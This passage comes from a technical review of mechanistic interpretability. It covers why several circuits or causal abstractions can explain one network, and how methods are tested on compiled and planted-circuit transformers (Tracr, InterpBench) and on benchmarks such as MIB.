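- **Find the circuit, then interpret it.** They tested every subgraph, kept those that compute XOR perfectly, and listed every consistent way to read their neurons as logic gates.
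- **Propose an algorithm, then locate it.** They took candidate algorithms and looked for every set of places in the network where the algorithm's variables had an IIA of 100%.

For one XOR network, the first strategy gave 85 perfect circuits with about 536 interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The second strategy gave 159 perfect mappings for two candidate algorithms.

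A network built by hand shows how such ambiguity can arise. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),$$

and outputs $h_1 - 2h_2$:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can read $h_1$ as "$x$ or $y$" and $h_2$ as "$x$ and $y$". The last step could then be "$h_1$ but not $h_2$" or "exactly one of $h_1$ and $h_2$". These rules differ only when $h_1$ is false and $h_2$ is true, which never happens on a real input. An interchange intervention can create this case by taking $h_1$ from the inputs 0, 0 and $h_2$ from 1, 1. The output is then −2, which fits the first rule but not the second if we read low outputs as 0.

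Interventions therefore eliminate some explanations, but the 159 mappings had all passed intervention tests, and some of the surviving explanations were incompatible with each other. Larger networks did not solve the problem, because they contain more subgraphs and more places where a variable could be. Training on several gates at once forces the same neurons to serve several purposes, but it did not make the explanations unique either. In part of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the team found 3,209 valid circuits.

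These counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model has. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model's inputs are far more varied and could rule out most candidates, but the model also has vastly more subgraphs. Researchers can't list them all, so the evidence for large models has to come from the particular alternatives they find.

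### Two inputs that are always equal

A false graph can also pass because the test inputs are too uniform. Jørgensen's blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes such a case. A network of this kind has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, hidden units $a = x_1$ and $b = x_2$, and an output equal to $a$, so $x_2$ has no effect on the output. In this example, the only test inputs are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

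In one candidate algorithm, a variable $M$ copies $x_2$ and the output copies $M$. This algorithm passes if $M$ corresponds to $a$, because $a$ equals $x_2$ on both test inputs and forcing $a$ to 0 or 1 changes the output just as forcing $M$ does. But the algorithm has the wrong input as the cause of the output, so on the input 0, 1 it outputs 1 while the network outputs 0.

Changing $x_2$ alone would reveal the mistake, but the resulting input would be outside the test set. Real data can lack such inputs too. In the refusal example from Mueller and colleagues, mentions of a demographic group often accompany toxic requests, and if they always did, no prompt in the data could separate the two explanations.

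### Alternative circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on purpose. They wanted circuits that could do a task with every other edge set to zero, which they call sheaves. After finding one circuit $R$, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The search minimised

$$F + aS + bC + cO,$$

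where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights. The first three terms are small for circuits that do the task ($F$), have few edges ($S$) and leave the rest of the model unable to do it ($C$). The last term, $O$, grows with the number of edges taken from $R$.

On the name-completion task, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. On other tasks, the overlap was 5% to 11%. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. That slightly understates the overlap on the name task, since two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges.

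In 20 searches on the name task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Despite the small overlap, these 11 edges suggest a common core, because 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. They also achieved over 90% accuracy on their own.

The team reduced this core to three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. With only these edges, the model got 86.7% of prompts right. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Searches that excluded all three edges failed on the task as a whole but succeeded when the team handled the two orders of the names separately.

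If both papers number heads the same way, head 10.7 is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's advantage in the full model. A circuit could then do the task in isolation using a head that normally hinders the task. A circuit's success in isolation is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it the same way in an ordinary run.

Chen, Jin and colleagues attribute the variety of circuits to the way edges' contributions add up. Suppose five edges add 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer if the total is at least 5. The edge worth 3 and one worth 2 are enough, and so are the remaining three. These two circuits share no edges, but neither is a backup for the other, since the model ordinarily adds all five. With thousands of edges, such cases become very common. The paper proves that, under assumptions of this kind,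 different circuits with little overlap exist.

In this example, the two circuits are samples from one calculation, not two rival methods. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. A model sees "A B C D" and later "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each token was in the training data, then ran the ACDC search three times for each band and for a mixed control. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

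The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this doesn't show that the model copies rare and common tokens differently. Edges found only in one band's circuits also helped with the other bands, and swapping internal states between bands worked. The edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so the search itself caused much of the difference between bands.

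To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two behaviors relied on different parts, the tests found different circuits with different functions. The tests on Pythia could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

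The choice of nodes also affects how similar two circuits appear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task, but those for unrelated tasks share most of their MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons differ between tasks but vary from one example to the next.

Yavuz shows in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that neurons can also be interchangeable. The questions had two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

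Across three small models, the full set changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results, but the pattern is plausible because a weak preference is easier to overturn. Copying activations from unrelated questions also lowered the preference for the right answer considerably, so some of the subsets may have disrupted that answer without supplying "Simba".

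### Preferring the sparsest circuit

Researchers often choose the smallest circuit that works. In the example with five edges, that leaves three candidates, because the edge worth 3 can pair with any of the three edges worth 2. Each pair omits three of the five edges that the model adds up. Removing one pair would not prevent the answer, because the remaining edges still total 5.

Smaller circuits can also be less accurate. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 is far smaller than the two large ones but fails on 13% of prompts, so the choice depends on how much error a researcher will accept. The smallest circuit that handles two kinds of prompt may also contain edges that aren't needed for either kind alone, as happened with the two orders of names.

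Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour seems to help more. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two targets. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34%. Fewer circuits can meet the second target, but 34% overlap is still far from a unique circuit. Some of the extra edges may also have nothing to do with choosing the name.

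### Testing the rest of the network

If a circuit contains the whole mechanism, the rest of the network should not be able to do the task. Both circuits in the five-edge example fail this requirement, because what remains outside each one totals 5.

The removal test does not distinguish between the two large circuits in GPT-2. With either one removed, the rest of the model chose the right name about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This is surprising, because the model without the first circuit still contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. The second circuit must either depend on the 96 edges it shares with the first or work only when the rest of the model is inactive. Either way, the removal test is not enough to show that a circuit is the only one.

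*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which testing the remainder did help. It belongs to a series of posts about choosing between circuits. An earlier post, *how far can observation take us*, had found that inputs and outputs alone could not separate the best candidates, even well beyond the training data. The authors then combined activations from two runs, one on a normal input and one on a corrupted input. They tested four properties:

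- **Sufficiency:** patching the circuit's normal activations into the corrupted run restores the behaviour.
- **Necessity:** patching its corrupted activations into the normal run destroys the behaviour.
- **Completeness:** patching normal activations everywhere outside the circuit does not restore the behaviour.
- **Independence:** patching corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit does not destroy it.

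Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only one set of nodes had the highest scores for both completeness and independence, but the tests did not determine the edges between those nodes. The leading versions had different edges but the same scores, and in some pairs neither version's edges were a subset of the other's.

### Choosing the range of inputs

A commenter on Jørgensen's post suggested that an explanation should come with a condition on its inputs, so the false algorithm would be labelled "valid when $x_1 = x_2$". This makes sense for trained networks, which may use methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. Jørgensen replied that with this condition the algorithm predicts correctly but is still not a good explanation, because $x_2$ does not cause the output.

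Another commenter pointed out more generally that, for any finite set of inputs, we can construct a second network that agrees with the first on all of them but behaves differently on a new one. An explanation that passes on the tested inputs may therefore fail for the second network. Jørgensen agreed that researchers need further assumptions to exclude such cases and should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

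Widening the range of inputs can expose false graphs. *poking and editing the circuits*, from the same series as the toy network above, notes that some circuits robust on one range of inputs diverged from the full network on another. But a graph found on a wide range can also combine separate mechanisms. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed two tasks, existing methods returned a single circuit for both.

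The same paper also compared variants of the same task, such as name completion with two or three people. For 136 pairs of variants, across four tasks and three models, it found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other. Circuits often failed this test. If only one of the two circuits works on both variants, it may contain the other's mechanism, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. In some pairs, including name-completion pairs in all three models, neither circuit worked on the other variant, which is good evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two.

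Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the same kind of test to token frequency, but in their case the circuits did transfer. The circuits had different edges in both studies, and only testing each circuit on the other's inputs showed whether the difference mattered.

### When two explanations count as one

Having several interpretations of one network is less of a problem if they are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With this definition, researchers can ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying what that interpretation is.

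Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. In each of $n$ rounds, it checks for both networks whether the network's internal representations are at least as close to its own variant's as to the other network's. "Close" here means that a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other. If $s$ is the number of times the variant wins, then

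$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should win about half of the $2n$ comparisons, which gives a congruity near 1. If it wins every time, the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

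For name completion, the average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. However, models in a family also have similar architectures and training data, which could by themselves make their representations alike. The method also needs a reliable circuit, because the circuit is used to determine which parts of the model can safely be changed. If several circuits are equally good, choosing a different one could give different variants.

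*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) compares circuits using a functional and a structural description. The functional description records what each component does, based on its causal effects and the roles of the tokens it handles. The structural description is a set of logical rules about the circuit's structure, which a program learns from examples. A general rule, such as "an attention head feeds an MLP layer", can cover more specific ones, so the rules can apply to models of different sizes. The descriptions distinguished tasks that rely on copying by attention heads from tasks that rely on MLP layers to bind information. The structural rules also separated circuits better than standard ways of comparing graphs. But the copying experiments showed that circuits with different structures can do the same computation, so the structural description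 has to be used alongside the functional one.

### Finding an abstraction without a hypothesis

A researcher who tests only two algorithms may miss a third that fits equally well. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead try to learn the high-level graph from the low-level variables. They assume that a few hidden factors carry all the influence between these variables, and ask under what conditions the data determine the factors.

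Suppose there are two factors, with these connections:

- $X_1$ and $X_2$ feed $Z_1$, which feeds $Y_1$ and $Y_2$.
- $X_2$ and $X_3$ feed $Z_2$, which feeds $Y_2$ and $Y_3$.

The arrows between the $X$ and $Y$ variables alone show that $X_1$ affects $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, that $X_3$ affects $Y_2$ and $Y_3$, and that $X_2$ affects all three. The outputs that $X_1$ affects identify the outputs of one factor, those that $X_3$ affects identify the outputs of the other, and $X_2$ affects the outputs of both. If $X_2$ were the only input, a single factor that fed all three outputs would fit just as well.

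Variables that feed only one factor, such as $X_1$ and $X_3$, are anchors, as are variables that receive input from only one factor, such as $Y_1$ and $Y_3$. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has an anchor of each kind, the low-level graph determines the connections to the factors, apart from how the factors are numbered. It does not determine the factors' values, because any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values works if the rules that use the factor change to match. If the rules for computing the factors are linear, the only possible relabellings are rescaling and shifting.

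In simulations where the theory allowed recovery up to rescaling and shifting, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to tell whether a number is divisible by 6 and learned three factors from each network's 96 neurons. The factors matched relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, much better than irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 5 (0.72 against 0.07 on a measure of dependence). One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on the measure of dependence. They could not tell whether their method had missed the concept or the networks used another strategy.

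The proofs also assume that the low-level graph meets the causal faithfulness condition, which the deterministic activations of a neural network generally violate. The researcher must know the number of factors in advance, and the team has not yet tested whether changing a learned factor changes the network's output as the graph predicts. For now, the method is better suited to proposing algorithms than to showing that one is unique.

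### Judging explanations by their use

Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation. On this pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable as long as they help people predict or control the network. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view that Nanda and others proposed in 2025. In that version, researchers choose measurable tasks as proxies for their real goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks.

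Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail at the real goal. The false algorithm in Jørgensen's puzzle, for example, predicts every output correctly when the two inputs are equal. A pragmatist who tested only such inputs would accept it and then make wrong predictions when the inputs differed. Uniqueness therefore still matters to a pragmatist, but only when competing explanations would lead to different decisions.

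The strength of the evidence should also match the claim. Joshi and colleagues use the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished, with a model's refusals as the example:

| Level | Question | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | Someone can predict refusals from this layer. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusals under the tested conditions. |
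| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | That change would have prevented this particular failure. |

Patching usually provides evidence at the second, interventional level, which is too weak to identify a unique refusal circuit. Even counterfactual evidence is not enough, because showing that a circuit is unique requires ruling out the alternatives within a stated class.

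In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to the three levels, and they acknowledge that some authors may use these words only by convention.

The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, someone who only wants to classify inputs can use any reversible linear mixture of the underlying variables. Steering a model requires separating the subspace for one concept from the others, although the coordinates within it can remain mixed. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating each variable, because changing a mixture would also change the other variables in it.

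## Tests on networks whose causal graph is known

Several causal graphs can fit the same network, so researchers need to test which methods find the right one. They can build a network that carries out a chosen algorithm, run their methods on it, and compare the results with the algorithm's causal graph.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do. Some RASP instructions apply a function to each token separately, and the compiler turns these into MLP layers. Others average a value over selected tokens, and the compiler turns these into attention heads.

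One program computes what share of the letters so far are "x":

1. Give each letter the value 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not.
2. At each position, average these values over all the letters so far.

For the input "xacx", the first step gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler draws the program as a graph, turns each operation into a block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. The stream in this model has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two computed variables. The causal graph, which runs from the letters to "is it x?" to the share, is therefore correct by construction.

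Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. They trained the matrix to produce correct outputs and to keep the activations at every layer close to the originals.

The letter-counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its activations and those of the compiled version fell to about 0.8 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). The compiled model has a separate dimension for each position a number might move to, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as a single quantity. Even this restricted kind of training changed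 the mechanism, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

### Training a network to obey a graph

Another approach starts with an ordinary network and trains it to follow a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training for this purpose. The researcher first decides which part of the network should hold each of the algorithm's variables. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

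$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{\text{swap}}(b,s),\, N_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big),$$

where $A_{\text{swap}}$ and $N_{\text{swap}}$ are again the outputs of the algorithm and the network after a swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) minimises almost the same quantity, but it keeps the network fixed and trains the alignment map.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. According to the paper, reducing this loss to zero guarantees that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. However, other algorithms may also be causal abstractions of the same network. Network A, for example, already has zero loss for both $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$.

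The loss also does not test any part of the network that the researcher did not assign to a variable. Suppose an algorithm computes $V = 3x$ and outputs $V + 2$. A network has hidden units $u = 3x$, $v = x$ and $w = x$, and outputs $u + 2 + v - w$. If $u$ corresponds to $V$, every swap succeeds. For instance, with base 1 and source 4, copying $u$ from the source gives 12 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. But copying only $v$ changes the output from 5 to 8, when it should have no effect.

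Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, closed this gap with a strict version of the training, which combines three losses:

- **Interchange loss:** swapping a part that holds a variable should change the output as the algorithm predicts.
- **Strictness loss:** swapping a part that holds no variable should leave the output correct.
- **Behaviour loss:** the network should give the correct output when nobody intervenes.

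They used it to make InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of these, the algorithm came from a compiled program, such as one that detects spam keywords or removes repeated tokens. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of the name-completion circuit from GPT-2 small. The new models have up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit.

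In the 16 main models and the name-completion model, swapping a single node outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and in most cases never changed it. When Gupta and colleagues trained models without the strictness loss, some nodes outside the circuit had large effects.

Even so, the planted circuits sometimes failed the usual test of circuit faithfulness. When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. For the model that computes the share of "x", none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25.

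The test itself may have caused this, since replacing many activations at once can put the network into states it never normally reaches. But the planted circuit may also not be quite the whole mechanism. Training had swapped nodes outside the circuit one at a time, so two of them could still act as backups for each other. For 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside nodes together, which discourages such backups.

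### Which methods found the planted circuits

Before InterpBench, a comparison on a few tasks found no significant difference between ACDC, which removes edges one by one, and Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over nodes. That comparison relied partly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, so a method could score lower for finding a real part of a circuit that they had missed.

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models and scored each method by AUROC, which measures how well it ranked the planted edges above the others. A score of 1 means that every planted edge ranks above every edge that wasn't planted, and random guessing would give 0.5. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half.

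| Other method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat the first two methods. Its lead over the other two was small, and the p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence in a study that made ten such comparisons.

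EAP may have done poorly because of how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. EAP estimates effects from gradients at a single point, so small gradients would reduce its accuracy most. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple models will not work on large ones. That inference is doubtful for EAP, because a network trained in the ordinary way need not have such small gradients.

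### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on real language models. Its four main tasks are name completion, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, although not every model can do every task. Researchers submit their results to two public leaderboards, which use a private test set. For name completion, that set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

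Nobody knows the true causal graphs of these four models, so the benchmark cannot check whether a method has found them. It measures how the models behave under intervention. For circuits, it uses the same faithfulness score $f$ as Marks and colleagues, with 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. The benchmark measures $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and estimates two areas:

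$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges. CPR, the performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the distance from the model, is lowest for circuits that behave most like the full model. If a method leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score, its circuits might have $f = 1.2$ at every size. CPR would then be 1.2, which looks better than the full model, but CMD would be 0.2 instead of 0.

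These areas depend mostly on large circuits, since circuits larger than a fifth of the model cover 80% of the range of sizes. A method whose circuits failed completely below 10% of the edges and were perfect above it would have a CMD of only 0.1. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the method can find the small graphs that researchers want to read.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a planted name-completion circuit, where they could score the edges directly. The table shows some of the results for name completion.

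| Method | Planted edges, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
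| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to EAP, did best on average across the benchmark when it averaged gradients over inputs. Averaging over activations gave similar CMD scores but took longer. A method that learns a mask over edges was also competitive where the team could run it.

A method's score on behaviour did not reliably predict how well it recovered the planted edges. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but ranked the planted edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because exact patching is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which compares activations without intervening, found the planted edges as well as EAP-IG over inputs did, but its circuits reproduced the language models'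 behaviour much less well.

Mean ablation made EAP slightly better at finding planted edges but much worse on GPT-2 small. The benchmark tests circuits with resampling, so it favours methods that also search with resampling. However, the comparison used only one planted model, and the ranking might differ with more of them.

Overlap and faithfulness scores also measure different things. A method can recover most of the planted edges but miss one that the task requires. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 research in which moderate overlap between two circuits did not predict faithfulness. They also report that on name completion, different combinations of method and metric find different parts of the known circuit in GPT-2 small, and none finds all of it.

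### How the benchmark scores causal variables

In the second part of the benchmark, researchers try to find where a model stores a given variable. They submit a set of features, which the benchmark scores mainly by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On multiple-choice questions, for example, one variable is the position of the right answer. If the answer is the fourth option in the base and the second in the source, replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model choose the second option in the base. Some sources use different letters for their options, so that a method cannot succeed by copying the letter.

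The table gives the average IIA across layers for three variables. The third comes from an extra set of questions about cities.

| Features | Answer position, Llama | Carry-one, Llama | Continent of a city, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78% | 52% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 57% | 52% | 63% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder latents | 56% | 41% | 64% |
| The whole state | 49% | 35% | 48% |

DAS scored highest overall, and sparse-autoencoder latents were generally no better than neurons. The comparison partly favours DAS, because it learns new directions for each variable by maximising the kind of score that the benchmark reports. The other methods use the same score, but only to choose among existing features.

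For the name-completion variables in GPT-2 small, the team instead measured the error in predicting the gap between the two names' scores. Assigning whole heads to each variable partly separated the repeated name's position from its identity. Of the four heads that steer attention, the best division assigned three to position and one to identity. DAS reduced the error further, from 2.26 to 1.93 for position and from 2.67 to 2.19 for identity.

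For the carry-one variable, DAS reached only 66% in Llama even in the best layer, and the results in Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may have no such variable or may store it nonlinearly, and without a known graph the score cannot distinguish these cases. They wrote that beating these baselines would require genuine progress, but the more flexible map that Sutter and colleagues later fitted to Llama succeeded through a parasite feature. A benchmark based on IIA alone could reward such a map.

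### Telling correct abstractions from wrong ones

A score that can reward a wrong explanation needs testing itself. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten systems with known high-level explanations. These included a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, several electronic circuits and a 6502 computer processor. Only one was a neural network, a Tracr transformer that ranks the numbers in a list. For each system, the team wrote down a correct explanation and an alignment, then made broken versions by changing the explanation, the system or the alignment.

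A good metric should give a low error to the correct explanation and a high error to the broken versions. Metrics based on causal abstraction did this best. Measures of how well an explanation predicts outputs often failed to give the broken versions a high error. Some measures of information or of sensitivity to inputs gave high errors even to correct explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also designed six failures that are hard to detect. In one, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the false explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Both give $z = 2x + 3$ on every input. Forcing $m$ to 6 reveals the difference, because $z$ becomes 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation.

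IIA does not detect this failure because it compares only outputs. Copying $m$ from a run with $x = 4$ sets $m$ to 8 in the system and 12 in the explanation, but $z$ is 11 in both.

The team's own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), averages the distance between the two sides of the commuting equation over many interventions $i$:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))\big)\Big].$$

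Here $L$ is the detailed system, $H$ is the explanation and $D$ is the distance. Some interventions also disturb variables of $L$ that $H$ omits. If omitting them is correct, disturbing them should change nothing. The table shows which failures each metric detected.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without disturbing omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable scales the output | No | No | Yes |
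| Two omitted variables form a backup path | No | No | Yes |
| The intermediate variable has the wrong value | No | Yes | Yes |
| It includes an arrow that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its rule is wrong for a value that never occurs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It lacks an arrow that does exist | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two results for IIA are puzzling and may depend on how the team implemented it. The usual form of IIA should miss the failure involving a value that never occurs on any input, because that value cannot be copied from an ordinary run. It should detect the missing arrow, because copying the intermediate variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's. IIA's failure to detect the wrong intermediate value, however, follows from its definition.

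CAE's perfect record also calls for some caution, because the team that proposed the metric designed the six failures. In at least eight of the ten larger systems, the explanation left out no variables that the extra test could disturb, so most of the support for that test comes from the first two rows of the table. CAE also takes the alignment as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still make a false explanation pass by choosing a sufficiently contrived map, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

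For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish the correct explanation from a broken one, but rare errors take more interventions to find. In the Tracr transformer, the team tested an algorithm that was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest. This happens less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length. By the same reasoning, it would take about 3,000 random interventions to detect, with 95% confidence, an error that affects one input in a thousand.

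### From planted graphs to trained networks

InterpBench models resemble ordinary networks in some respects. Their weights are distributed much like those of networks that Gupta and colleagues trained normally on the same tasks. When the team removed the nodes that ACDC rejected at different thresholds, the accuracy of the normally trained networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of the InterpBench models and 0.57 with that of compiled models. ACDC was also generally less successful at recovering the planted circuits in InterpBench models than in compiled ones, so testing a method only on compiled models probably overstates how well it works.

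Planted circuits are still much easier to distinguish from the rest of the network than circuits in language models. In InterpBench's name-completion model, swapping a node in the circuit changed the answer at least 48% of the time, and swapping any other node changed it at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8% for nodes in the published circuit and 0.9% for the rest, and some nodes outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which affected almost every answer but was not part of the original circuit study. A threshold that separates the two groups in the planted model would misclassify many nodes in GPT-2.

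Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so the models don't test whether a method can separate the chosen circuit from thousands of others that share its neurons. The models have too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. Their graphs specify what whole heads and MLP layers do, but not which directions inside them carry each variable. Gupta and colleagues propose training each model to contain many circuits. They also propose planting variables in subspaces, which would allow a direct test of DAS.

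Every planted network has a small graph to find, and this is the hardest difference from ordinarily trained networks to remove. An ordinarily trained network may spread its computation over so many parts that no small graph describes it well, in which case the search should fail. Tests that only reward finding the planted edges cannot show whether a method would recognise such a case. Methods can report structure that training did not produce. Researchers using flexible alignment maps found a name-completion algorithm even in untrained Pythia models. Méloux and colleagues' study comes closer to testing for this error because it includes broken explanations that a metric has to reject, but each system in the study also has a simple, correct explanation. A more direct test would include networks that do a task without any small graph, and would count any graph a method reports for them as an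 error.
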